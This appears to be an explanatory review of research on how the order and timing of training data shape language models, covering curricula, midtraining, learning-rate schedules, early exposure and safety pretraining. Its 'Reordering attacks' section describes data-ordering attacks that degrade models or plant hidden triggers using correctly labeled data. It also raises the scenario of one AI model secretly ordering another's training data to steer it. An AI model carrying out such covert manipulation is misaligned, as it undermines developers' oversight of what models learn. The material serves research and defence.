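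In the first order in the table, the first number in the pair rises in steps of 99. At frequency 101, a step of 99 is 101 × 99 / 9973, or about 1.003 turns, so neighboring examples have almost the same angle. By the third pass, frequency 101 was the strongest in the model's number representations. It emerged with all six seeds LeDoux tried, even though each seed changed both the starting weights and the selection of training pairs. With the repeated random shuffle, the strongest early frequency was 2205 instead. No individual pair contains information about steps of 99, so the model must have learned it from the order of the data.

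It is less certain that consecutive steps carried this information. Changing the order of the examples also changes which ones share a batch, and LeDoux did not separate the two effects. In the sorted order, every batch contained similar first numbers, which could have favored frequency 101 regardless of the batch before it. LeDoux also estimated how much of the gradient depended on order by comparing each pass with three reshuffled passes from the same weights. The share was 83 to 89% for all four orders, so its size can't explain why only two of them worked. LeDoux argues that the result depends instead on whether this part of the gradient is consistent and useful for the task.

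The repeated shuffle worked with all six seeds, and the sorted order worked with five but stalled at 20 to 25% accuracy with the sixth, so the success of the fixed orders doesn't depend on a single run. But LeDoux tried the reshuffled order with only one seed. The code and data are public, and replicating the main result would take less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor. A particularly useful replication would keep the same examples together in each batch but change the order of the batches on every pass.

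Even an exact replication would not show that a fixed order could affect a language model this much. The proposed mechanism depends on repeating the same order over hundreds of passes, but pretraining usually presents most text only once. Modular addition is also an unusually favorable task. LeDoux argues that almost any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains some useful periodic pattern, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a fixed order of text documents.

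The effect also shrank when the data was less sparse. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all possible pairs for training, the reshuffled model also learned to add, so order changed only the speed of learning. The model trained with the repeated shuffle needed 9% fewer passes with the usual amount of weight decay, and 32% fewer with a tenth as much. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' finding that training history matters most when many answers fit the data. Even in the harder task, the reshuffled model might have learned to add with much longer training.

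Some evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that a well-chosen order can speed up learning. LeDoux cites GraB, a 2022 method from Lu and colleagues that uses gradients from earlier passes to choose the next order. It trained models faster than reshuffling did, on both images and text. That supports using order to save computation, but doesn't show that order can control what a language model learns.

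### Reordering attacks

If the order of training data can help a model learn, someone who controls that order could also use it to do harm. LeDoux worries that one AI model might choose the order of another's training data and influence what it learns, without either model's developers noticing. Inspecting the examples would not reveal the problem, so LeDoux recommends that an independent process shuffle them.

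In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed that training data can be ordered to damage a model. When they rearranged whole batches without changing their contents, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from about 91% to between 78 and 80%. On a harder image collection, it fell from about 76% to between 51 and 54%. The same change had almost no effect on a small text classifier.

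Moving examples between batches did far more damage, reducing the image classifiers' accuracy to roughly chance. This is another reason to suspect that batch membership contributed to LeDoux's result. One of the harmful orders ran from easy to hard, like a curriculum.

Shumailov and colleagues also report making an image classifier respond to a hidden trigger using only genuine, correctly labeled images. They chose images whose combined gradient imitated that of harmful data. Because this selection can change how often each image appears, the result is weaker evidence against Betker's claim than a result from only rearranging batches.

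LeDoux's failed run with pairs sorted by answer supports the more basic finding that a bad order can prevent learning, but it doesn't test hidden triggers. Both studies used small models and many passes through the data, but an attacker might not need many passes. Shumailov and colleagues found that a single pass in a harmful order could be enough to erase what a model had learned.

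## Keeping the best data for the end of pretraining

The most common curriculum is much coarser than sorting by difficulty. Developers train a model mainly on web text, then shift the mixture towards carefully selected text, mathematics and code while the learning rate falls. *Zamba* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, credits MiniCPM's developers with publishing the first detailed account of this method, also in 2024. Several other developers soon reported that the method had significantly improved their models.

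*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a typical recipe. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model first trained on 5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. In midtraining, it trained on a much smaller mixture of filtered web text, Wikipedia, academic papers, code and mathematics problems while the learning rate fell to zero. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers ran this phase three times on 100 billion tokens and once on 300 billion, shuffling the data differently each time. They then averaged the resulting models, which treats the effect of the shuffle as noise.

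Soofi S, a current open model, was trained far longer on its selected data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model trained on about 5 trillion tokens of high-quality English and German text while the learning rate fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, then on another 1.6 trillion tokens from the same mixture at a constant 10⁻⁵. The developers also tried lowering the rate to zero over a further 300 billion tokens, but discarded the result because it was not clearly better.

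*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, says that good data saved until the learning rate is low "leaves a more lasting imprint". The success of models trained this way is weak evidence for that claim, because developers tend to change several things at once. A Tamil model's training loss dropped when its final phase began, but the learning rate, data mixture and sequence length had all just changed. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) concludes that the drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

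Some of the improvement comes from lowering the learning rate, regardless of which data is used. In the OLMo 2 experiments, pretraining at a higher learning rate produced a worse model, and the larger improvement from midtraining only made up the difference.

### How much of an update survives

Data at the end of pretraining has one advantage and one disadvantage. The model does little further training that could overwrite what it learned, but a low learning rate makes each step smaller. For AdamW, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, combine the two in one formula. An AdamW step is

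new parameters = (1 − ηλ) × old parameters − η × scaled gradient

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which makes old updates fade. In a run of T steps, the update at step i therefore keeps a share of the final parameters proportional to

ηᵢ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

The first factor is the size of the step, and the others are the shrinkage at each later step.

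Suppose ηλ is constant at 0.001. An update made 2,000 steps before the end keeps 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, of its original size. The newest update counts most, so the best place for good data is the very end.

The answer changes if the learning rate falls to zero. The table compares the constant rate with a linear decay over 100,000 steps, in which ηλ starts at 0.001. It shows what remains of each update, as a percentage of a new update at the full learning rate.

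| Steps before the end | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 6.1% |
| 20,000 | almost 0 | 2.7% |
| 30,000 | almost 0 | 0.3% |

Under linear decay, the share left by an update made s steps before the end is about (s/T) × exp(−ηλs²/2T), where η is the peak learning rate. This share is largest when s = √(T/(ηλ)), which is 10,000 steps here. An update made 1,000 steps before the end leaves less than a sixth of that maximum.

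In the OLMo 2 midtraining run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the last 23 million or so tokens had no effect on the model's parameters. The run had slightly more data than its learning-rate schedule allowed for, so the learning rate was zero for the last 11 of 23,852 updates.

The formula measures how much of an update remains in the parameters, not how much learning the model retains. An old update can survive but stop being useful once the rest of the network has changed.

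### Sorting text from poor to good

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how data order interacts with the learning rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 30 billion tokens of web text in different orders. A simple classifier had scored each document's quality by how closely the document resembled example instructions and popular answers from a forum for simple explanations. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

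| Learning rate | Shuffled | Poor to good | Good to poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Gradual decay throughout (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| Constant, then decay near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 | not reported |

With a constant learning rate, sorting the data from worst to best scored 1.6 points higher than shuffling it. The gain was only 0.6 points when the learning rate decayed gradually, and sorting scored 0.2 points lower than shuffling when the rate fell near the end of training. In further runs, sorting improved the loss less when the decay was longer or the final learning rate was lower. Luo and colleagues suggest that this explains many earlier disappointing results with curricula, since researchers usually tested them with a decaying learning rate.

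These results count against even the weakest reading of Betker's claim, at least for a model of this size. Reversing the sorted order lowered the score by 3.6 points with a constant learning rate and by 2.1 with gradual decay. The learning rate mattered about as much as the order, since the average for shuffled text was 47.8 or 50.6 depending on the schedule.

The 1.6-point gain is less solid than it looks. Sorting added 5.6 and 9.0 points on two related sets of school science questions, but the sorted model did slightly worse on average on the other six benchmarks. Luo and colleagues also report only one score for each condition and did not repeat the runs with other seeds. The loss on new text shows the same pattern, but they measured it on documents with very high quality scores, so the pattern may arise partly because the sorted model had seen similar documents most recently.

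They propose either lowering the learning rate to about a third of its peak instead of a three-hundredth, or keeping it constant and averaging the last six checkpoints. The constant rate keeps the late steps at full size, and averaging reduces noise much as decay does. Sorted text with averaging scored 50.95, slightly above the best shuffled run without averaging, while shuffled text with averaging scored 49.94. Sorting, averaging and a moderate decay together beat shuffled text with ordinary decay by 1.64 points.

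To imitate midtraining, Luo and colleagues trained a model on 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text and then 5 billion tokens of better text. Averaging, combined with sorting the text from worst to best within each phase, gained 1.2 points over the usual method. Sorting only the better text gained nothing. They suggest that putting the worst text first gives the model time to forget it.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar interaction when a developer adds a whole new source. A 630-million-parameter model was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed share of mathematics. Only the placement of the mathematics within this second phase varied. With a 10% share, for example, it could fill the last tenth of the phase or make up half of the last fifth. When the learning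 rate fell throughout the phase, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics, but when the rate was constant, saving it all for the end was best. The same reversal occurred with three different amounts of mathematics and in a 3-billion-parameter model of another design.

The same paper explains this with a simplified mathematical model of training. When the learning rate is constant, the mathematics examples move the model being trained equally far in total whenever they come, so their timing affects only how much noise from other steps remains. Putting them all at the end removes the most noise. When the learning rate is falling, earlier examples get larger steps, which can outweigh the benefit of putting the mathematics last.

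The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that tested this, the best decay covered the last 10 to 40% of the period containing mathematics. Soofi S's learning rate began falling at the start of its high-quality phase, which by this result was too early. But that phase was more than 200 times as long as the mathematics period in the experiment, so the result may not carry over.

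### Finding the best place for good data

Bergsma and colleagues developed a way to find which part of a training run a model retains best. They train a model on shuffled text, then use the finished model to recompute the loss on every training batch in the original order. If the model had retained all the batches equally well, the losses would form a flat line. Instead, the curve has a low point, and they predicted that good data would help most there.

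To test this, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture containing much more code. They trained ten models with each of three learning-rate schedules, putting the code-rich block in a different tenth of the run for each model. The models saw the same amount of each kind of text, so the main difference was when they saw the code-rich block. With all three schedules, the loss on new text from the code-rich mixture was lowest when the block was at the low point of the curve.

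The most informative schedule kept the learning rate at its peak for 70% of the run and then cut it to a hundredth of that. The best place for the code was before the cut. A developer might have put it after the cut instead, because the ordinary training loss fell steadily there.

By the AdamW formula, in a run of 100,000 steps with ηλ at 0.001 before the learning rate is cut, an update made just before the cut keeps about 74% of its size to the end, because the later steps are too small to shrink it much. An update made just after the cut starts at only 1% of the size of one made just before.

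When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the curve turned up again shortly before the end. The best place for the best data was therefore probably a little before the final steps, as the formula predicts.

Training a large model once to find the low point and again to use it would be far too expensive, so Bergsma and colleagues looked for a way to predict the curve. They measured about 600 curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. For a given schedule, the shape depended mainly on

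τ = 1 / (ηλT)

which is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect on the shape if it changed τ by the same amount. Large changes to momentum made little difference.

AdamW's weighting alone was not enough to predict the curve. Bergsma and colleagues compared two runs of a 3.9-billion-parameter model with the same data and settings, one starting from random parameters and the other from a trained model. AdamW weighted the updates identically in both, but the curves differed. The prediction therefore also discounts updates from early in training, which lose their usefulness as the network changes:

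predicted curve = 1 − √c(t) × tᵐ

Here t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the share from AdamW, and m is an exponent fitted on the smallest models. The predicted and measured shapes had a correlation of about 0.98, even for much larger models.

Bergsma and colleagues use this method to explain a puzzling result from Llama 3. Its developers found that training on mathematics problems at the end of pretraining greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a final phase of 40 million tokens, in which the learning rate fell to zero. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the largest model processed 16 million tokens per step, so this phase lasted about three steps, with the learning rate below 10⁻⁶. That is a plausible explanation, though the larger model may also have had less to learn from the problems.

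Their largest placement test continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already seen 900 billion tokens. They trained it on another 18 billion tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token block with extra mathematics. Putting the block halfway through gave a lower loss on mathematical text than putting it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.01 on a loss of about 1.79, which is unsurprising because the block was 0.14% of all the training. At the highest learning rate, the model ended up worse on mathematical text than before the extra training, even with the better placement.

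### What changes after fine-tuning

These placement experiments measured models at the end of pretraining, but most users only use models after post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, argue that midtraining helps by giving a model data partway between ordinary web text and the later task. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, added specialized data partway through for some of them, and then fine-tuned the models on various tasks.

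In the largest model, midtraining with 20% code reduced the fine-tuned model's loss on a Python task from 2.17 to 1.89. Midtraining with 12% mathematics reduced the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.94 to 0.85. After fine-tuning, both models also did slightly better on web text than models without the specialized data, so the gains did not come from forgetting more. Midtraining on unrelated data hardly helped. However, the models without midtraining saw only web text, so these comparisons changed the dataset as well as the timing.

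In other runs from the study, Liu and colleagues started adding code to the training data of small models after 42, 63 or 84 billion tokens, with shares of 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. The models that started later did worse on code, even though they saw about 13 billion tokens of it, compared with about 9 billion for the earliest start.

Switching entirely to code late in training also did worse than mixing in a little from early on. After fine-tuning on Python, a 160-million-parameter model whose training data was 20% code from near the start had a loss of 2.13. One that switched to pure code after 83 billion tokens had a loss of 2.22, even though it had trained on roughly twice as much code.

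Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. But the learning rate was also falling throughout these runs, which could by itself explain why the models learned less from code introduced late. The falling rate is a weaker explanation for why, when code began after 105 billion tokens, a mixture with 80% code gave worse results on code than one with 10%. A low learning rate should limit the benefit of extra code, but it wouldn't obviously make extra code harmful.

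Another option is to keep the learning rate constant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues trained models with a constant rate and with several decaying schedules, then fine-tuned each on the same example answers. They searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the result. The table shows how many points, on average, the constant rate gained or lost against the best decaying schedule at each stage.

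| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and midtraining | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant rate gave worse results before fine-tuning and better results afterwards in every case, so a developer who picked the best model at the end of pretraining would have ended up with a worse one after fine-tuning. The gains are small, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation.

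Yano and colleagues think the reason is the shape of the loss around the finished parameters. They measured its sharpness, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. The loss was two to three times as sharp around models trained with a decaying learning rate, so a small change to their parameters tends to raise the loss more. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb those models more. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with performance after fine-tuning across the 1-billion-parameter models, but there were only seven.

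A constant learning rate also keeps update steps full-sized during midtraining, which may contribute to the gains in the runs that include it. This can't explain the results in the first two rows of the table, because those models trained on a single source throughout pretraining. Yano and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the advantage might not hold after preference training or reinforcement learning.

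These runs clearly count against the strictest reading of Betker's claim, which includes behavior after further training. The source of the text stayed the same and only the learning rate changed, yet the models responded differently to the same fine-tuning.

### Changing pronouns in the last part of training

An early experiment on late data measured social bias rather than general performance. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) for four models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed from a checkpoint with the optimizer's averages restored and used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 21%.

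They then tested whether the models matched pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways, such as linking a nurse with "she". The change reduced this tendency at every model size. The largest model went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their opposites, even though 93% of its training had used the original pronouns. A second test, which compared the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences, also showed less bias, especially in the larger models. The change had little effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text.

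The experiment isolates the effect of the pronouns well, because the original and altered runs were otherwise identical. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because Biderman and colleagues did not also change the pronouns in an equally long stretch earlier in training, which might have had a smaller effect, or none. Comparing changes to the last 7% and the last 21% of training doesn't isolate timing either, because the longer change altered three times as much text.

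The bias tests are also noisy. Biderman and colleagues were unsure whether the fluctuations in the second test came from the models or from the test itself. Van der Wal and colleagues later had the same problem with the PolyPythias runs. A reversal in the largest model is harder to dismiss as noise than a small shift. But training stopped when the altered text ended, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted through further training on text with ordinary pronouns.

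## Moving the same data from post-training into pretraining

To find out whether something a model has learned survives further training, researchers have to add another training phase and test the model again. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) does this with three phases. The model first learns to predict general web text, then trains on a target collection, such as music, and finally trains on something else, such as chemistry, which makes it forget some of the music. The first two phases represent the developer's work, and the third represents a customer adapting the finished model.

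Feng and colleagues vary how much of the target collection the model sees early, mixed into the web text, up to one full pass through the collection. They call this early exposure. Most of their models have 135 million parameters and train on about 10 billion tokens in the first phase. The largest music collection has 300 million tokens, about 3% of that. They also train models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens.

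### Music first, then chemistry

In one experiment, every model trained on the whole music collection in the second phase, repeating it until the loss on held-out music stopped falling. Any music a model saw before then was in addition to this. At the end of the second phase, the models had nearly the same music loss regardless of how much music they had seen early. After the chemistry phase, the models that had seen more music early had a lower music loss. This held for music collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

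The models with early exposure saw more music in total, so the comparison isn't matched. The difference is at most one pass through the music data, while the second phase could run for up to 2 billion tokens, or nearly seven passes through the largest collection. The extra pass might still explain part of the benefit.

A second experiment removes this problem by training each model on the music exactly once across the first two phases, so putting a quarter of it in pretraining leaves three-quarters for the second phase. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the music loss worse at the end of the second phase but better after the chemistry phase. The model with all its music in the second phase went from best at music before the chemistry phase to worst after it. Since the amount of music was equal, the reversal must come from when the models were trained on it.

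The size of the effect is hard to determine. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, plots the music losses but doesn't list their values. The axes run from about 1.4 to 2.2 for the first experiment and 1.6 to 2.4 for the second. Each range of about 0.8 covers three collection sizes, before and after chemistry, so the effect of placement is probably well below that.

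The best share to move into pretraining is also unclear. Feng and colleagues write that retention improved consistently as the share rose, but also that the optimum lies between the two extremes. If retention kept improving up to 100%, putting all the music in pretraining would maximize retention. An intermediate share would then be best only for a developer who also cares about performance before the customer's fine-tuning.

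With early exposure, the model also sees the music interleaved with web text instead of on its own, so both the timing and the mix change. To test interleaving separately, Feng and colleagues mixed a little web text into the second phase, a technique called replay. At 135 million parameters, replay reduced later forgetting even without early exposure. At 1 billion parameters, it had little effect, whether web text made up 1% or 10% of the phase. Interleaving late in training therefore doesn't seem to fully replace early exposure, but a better test would interleave the same music at different points in pretraining.

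These two experiments used fixed training settings, but a customer could choose others. With a low learning rate in the third phase, the model forgets less music but learns less chemistry. Feng and colleagues therefore trained models with many settings and compared the best combinations of music loss and chemistry loss that each method reached. They did the same for three other sequences: music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music.

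Early exposure to the target data improved the trade-off between remembering it and learning a new task in all four sequences at 135 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, it helped when the target was music or Tulu 3, a modern instruction mixture, but made no noticeable improvement with FLAN, an older instruction collection. The settings for the larger models list only one seed per phase, so the FLAN result could be noise or a real limit.

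Two models can therefore look alike when a developer tests them and still differ after a customer fine-tunes them. Yano and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the learning rate in pretraining. The matched music experiment is more direct evidence against the strictest reading of Betker's claim, because it kept the same examples and repetitions and changed only their placement.

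### Why early exposure might protect what a model learns

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to the target material early stores it in specialized features, which later training on other subjects doesn't change. Without early exposure, the model has to adapt features that it also uses for other text, and training on the next task changes them again.

A model with three weights, s, a and b, is enough to illustrate the idea. Its output is s on general text and chemistry, and s + p on music, where p = a × b. The target output is 1 for general text and chemistry, and 2 for music. Both a and b start at 0.01.

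| | After general text | After music | After chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without early exposure | s = 1, p ≈ 0 | s ≈ 2, p ≈ 0 | s = 1, p ≈ 0 |
| With early exposure | s = 1, p = 1 | s = 1, p = 1 | s = 1, p = 1 |

Without early exposure, the music phase changes almost only s. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so p hardly grows while both are tiny. Training on chemistry then returns s to 1, and the squared error on music rises from 0 to about 1. With early exposure, general text keeps s near 1 while the music examples push the sum towards 2, so p has time to grow. Both models have no error on music after the second phase, but only the model with early exposure keeps that result after the chemistry phase.

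The paper's formal argument uses a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features before weak ones. A feature that matters only for the target data has strength β in that data and zero in general text. If the target data makes up a share α of pretraining, the feature's strength becomes αβ, which may be enough for the network to learn it.

The proof has a problem, however. Let σ be the strength of a shared feature in general text and σ′ its strength in the target data. The proof assumes that σ′ exceeds σ by more than some amount c, and that β is less than c/2, so σ′ must be more than 2β. It also assumes that

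αβ > (1 − α)σ + ασ′

But the right-hand side is then more than 2αβ, so the assumptions can't all hold. The three-weight example shows that the mechanism is possible, but the theorem as stated adds little support. Feng describes the theory as illustrating a mechanism, not proving anything about modern language models.

Some of the experimental evidence fits this explanation. Models with early exposure lost less of their performance on web text, as one would expect if learning music disturbed fewer shared features. Feng and colleagues also studied OLMo 2 7B. They used the base model's loss on each of 50,000 instruction examples to measure how familiar it was before fine-tuning, then trained the fine-tuned model on 52 million tokens of chemistry. Among examples with similar losses before the chemistry training, the model forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.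 However, familiar examples may differ in other ways, such as using more ordinary language, and none of these experiments directly tests for specialized features.

Another explanation is that a model with early exposure has less left to learn in the second phase. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on how much general performance a model can lose while it trains on a target:

rise in general loss ≤ −η × (sum of g_general · g_target over all steps) + η × C × (starting target loss − lowest possible target loss)

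Here η is the learning rate, the two g's are the gradients of the general and target losses, and C is an upper bound on the curvature of the general loss. Early exposure lowers the starting target loss, which shrinks the last term. This can explain why a model forgets less web text while learning music. It doesn't directly explain why the model later forgets less music while learning chemistry, since early exposure to music doesn't lower the starting loss on chemistry.

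### Repeating a small collection throughout pretraining

A developer with a small collection can also repeat it many times during pretraining. Baek and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tried this with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens. They used collections of music, mathematical proofs and chemistry, each about 300 million tokens. When a collection made up 5% of the pretraining tokens, it was repeated about 33 times. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same collection, stopping when the loss on held-out examples was lowest.

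| Collection | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed to match the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times |

The improvements in loss are small enough to fit the nearly flat music loss that Feng and colleagues found before the third phase. But they are as large as some gains from using a bigger model. On proofs, the model with early exposure beat an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. It also gained up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

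The models with early exposure saw the collection far more often, so this is not a matched comparison. It is still useful in practice, because the ordinary models could repeat the collection in fine-tuning for as long as it helped. After about five passes, their loss on held-out examples began to rise as they overfitted, learning details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Adding general text to fine-tuning slowed the overfitting, but the ordinary models still did not match those with early exposure. A model that had already seen the music more than 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model seeing it for the first time.

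Introducing specialized data late can work better when the dataset is small. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them in the last 20 billion of 200 billion pretraining tokens worked better than repeating them throughout the run. With 3 million tokens, even the late start led to too much overfitting. These results are a reason to doubt the paper's general advice to include specialized data "as early in training as possible".

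Early exposure also seems to help most when the rest of pretraining contains little relevant data. Baek and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with or without example translations in pretraining. As the share of ordinary Japanese text fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translations early rose from about 2% to 5%.

### Facts about invented people

Facts are a more dramatic example, because a model can memorize a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested this with 100,000 invented people, each with a short biography giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models trained on everyone's biography but on questions about only half the people. The test questions were about the other half, so a model could answer them only by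 using the biographies.

A model pretrained on the biographies and questions together answered 86.6% correctly. Another model, trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, answered only 9.7% correctly, even though it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Larger models, longer pretraining and many fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. A fine-tuning method that changes few of the model's weights did not solve it either, so forgetting the biographies during fine-tuning was not the main cause.

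The questions could come later without harm if the biographies were more varied.

| Biographies in pretraining | When the model saw the questions | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One version per person | During pretraining | 86.6% |
| One version per person | Afterwards | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | Afterwards | 41% |
| One wording, five orders of facts | Afterwards | 70% |
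| Five wordings, with the facts shuffled | Afterwards | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's activations partway through a biography. When the model had trained on one version of each biography, a classifier could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular sequence of earlier facts, instead of connecting the employer with the person. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply that sequence. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions, the classifier could identify nearly every fact as soon as the model had read the name.

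Mixing in the questions seems to produce the same connection in a different way. The model first learned the answers for the half of the people covered by its training questions, then connected those answers with the people's biographies. It could answer questions about the other half only later.

The two ways of using the questions are not closely matched. Questions made up 80% of the entries in mixed training, and accuracy was higher when their share was larger. A real pretraining corpus has a much smaller share of questions and answers, so the benefit of mixing might be smaller there. But lack of practice at answering questions doesn't easily explain the fine-tuned model's 9.7% accuracy, because it answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly.

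Later work supports the basic result. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar findings with 20 million people and models of 1 billion parameters, and cite another group that confirmed them with Llama 7B, which had already been through ordinary pretraining. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses 10,000 invented people and also concludes that training in two stages encourages memorization, while mixed training teaches usable knowledge.

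How much timing matters for a fact depends on the rest of the dataset. Facts about famous people appear on the web in many wordings, so a model can probably learn to answer questions about them later. Timing probably matters more for a fact that appears in only one document. Kleinman and colleagues found a similar pattern with incomplete tables.

### Reasoning data early or late

Developers usually teach models to write out their reasoning after most of pretraining is over. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether starting sooner helps. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained without dedicated reasoning data. For the other three, worked answers to questions, mostly about mathematics, code and science, made up 20% of the tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on a small set of high-quality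 reasoning examples.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, but twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The scores fall after fine-tuning because the later tests are harder. The last two rows resemble the music results because two models that scored the same before fine-tuning differed by more than four points after it. But these models trained on different data, and the paper reports one pretraining run for each, so the difference could have causes other than timing.

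Akter and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the model with no early reasoning data and the one with both sets. In the paper's own scores on the eight tests used at both stages, the gap between the models shrank from 20.8 points before reinforcement learning to 18.7 points after it, although the researchers write that it kept growing. Early reasoning data still gave a large advantage.

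The choice of fine-tuning data mattered about as much as early exposure to reasoning data. The three models given early reasoning data averaged 45.0 when Akter and colleagues fine-tuned them on the high-quality set, but only 31.5 when they used the large, varied set instead. That is barely above the 29.9 scored by the model with high-quality fine-tuning but no early reasoning data.

With twice as much fine-tuning, the model without early reasoning data still trailed the weakest of the other three by 3.3 points, down from 7.4. It scored slightly higher than that model in science (40.7 against 40.0) and came within 2.5 points in mathematics. Most of the remaining gap was in code, where it scored 14.6 against 24.8.

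Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for missing early data, but the training budgets were too unequal to show this. The models with early exposure trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, and answers in the high-quality set average just over 10,000 tokens, which makes roughly 50 billion tokens, or 100 billion when fine-tuning was doubled. The model without early exposure therefore trained on less than half as much reasoning data as the others, all of it at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixtieth of the peak rate in pretraining. A fair test would train both models on the same reasoning examples the same number of times, as Feng and colleagues did with music.

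## When safety data enters pretraining

Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can undo much of this even when the new data is harmless. Some researchers therefore put safety data into pretraining, hoping that what a model learns early will last longer. Their experiments have the same weakness as the comparison of early and late reasoning data. A model that starts on the data sooner usually sees more of it too, which makes the effect of timing hard to separate from the effect of amount.

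Korbak and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). During pretraining, they gave models a signal about how well the text matched human preferences, such as a label marking it as good or bad. At about 100 million parameters, these models wrote less toxic text than models that received the signal only in fine-tuning. This is a good practical reason to start early, but only weak evidence that timing made the difference, because a signal used throughout pretraining covers far more text than one added afterwards.

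### Starting after 0, 20 or 60% of training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, mostly educational web text, mathematics and code. Three models started receiving safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and trained only on text rated as safe until then. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

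The safety data comes from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), whose full recipe cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. For some of the data, a language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain why acting on them would be dangerous. The most harmful pages become short conversations in which one speaker asks for help with something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. Harmful text also gets a warning tag, a special token inserted with a 5% chance at each position, so a 200-token passage would contain about ten. The model learns from this to predict the tag wherever text is harmful.

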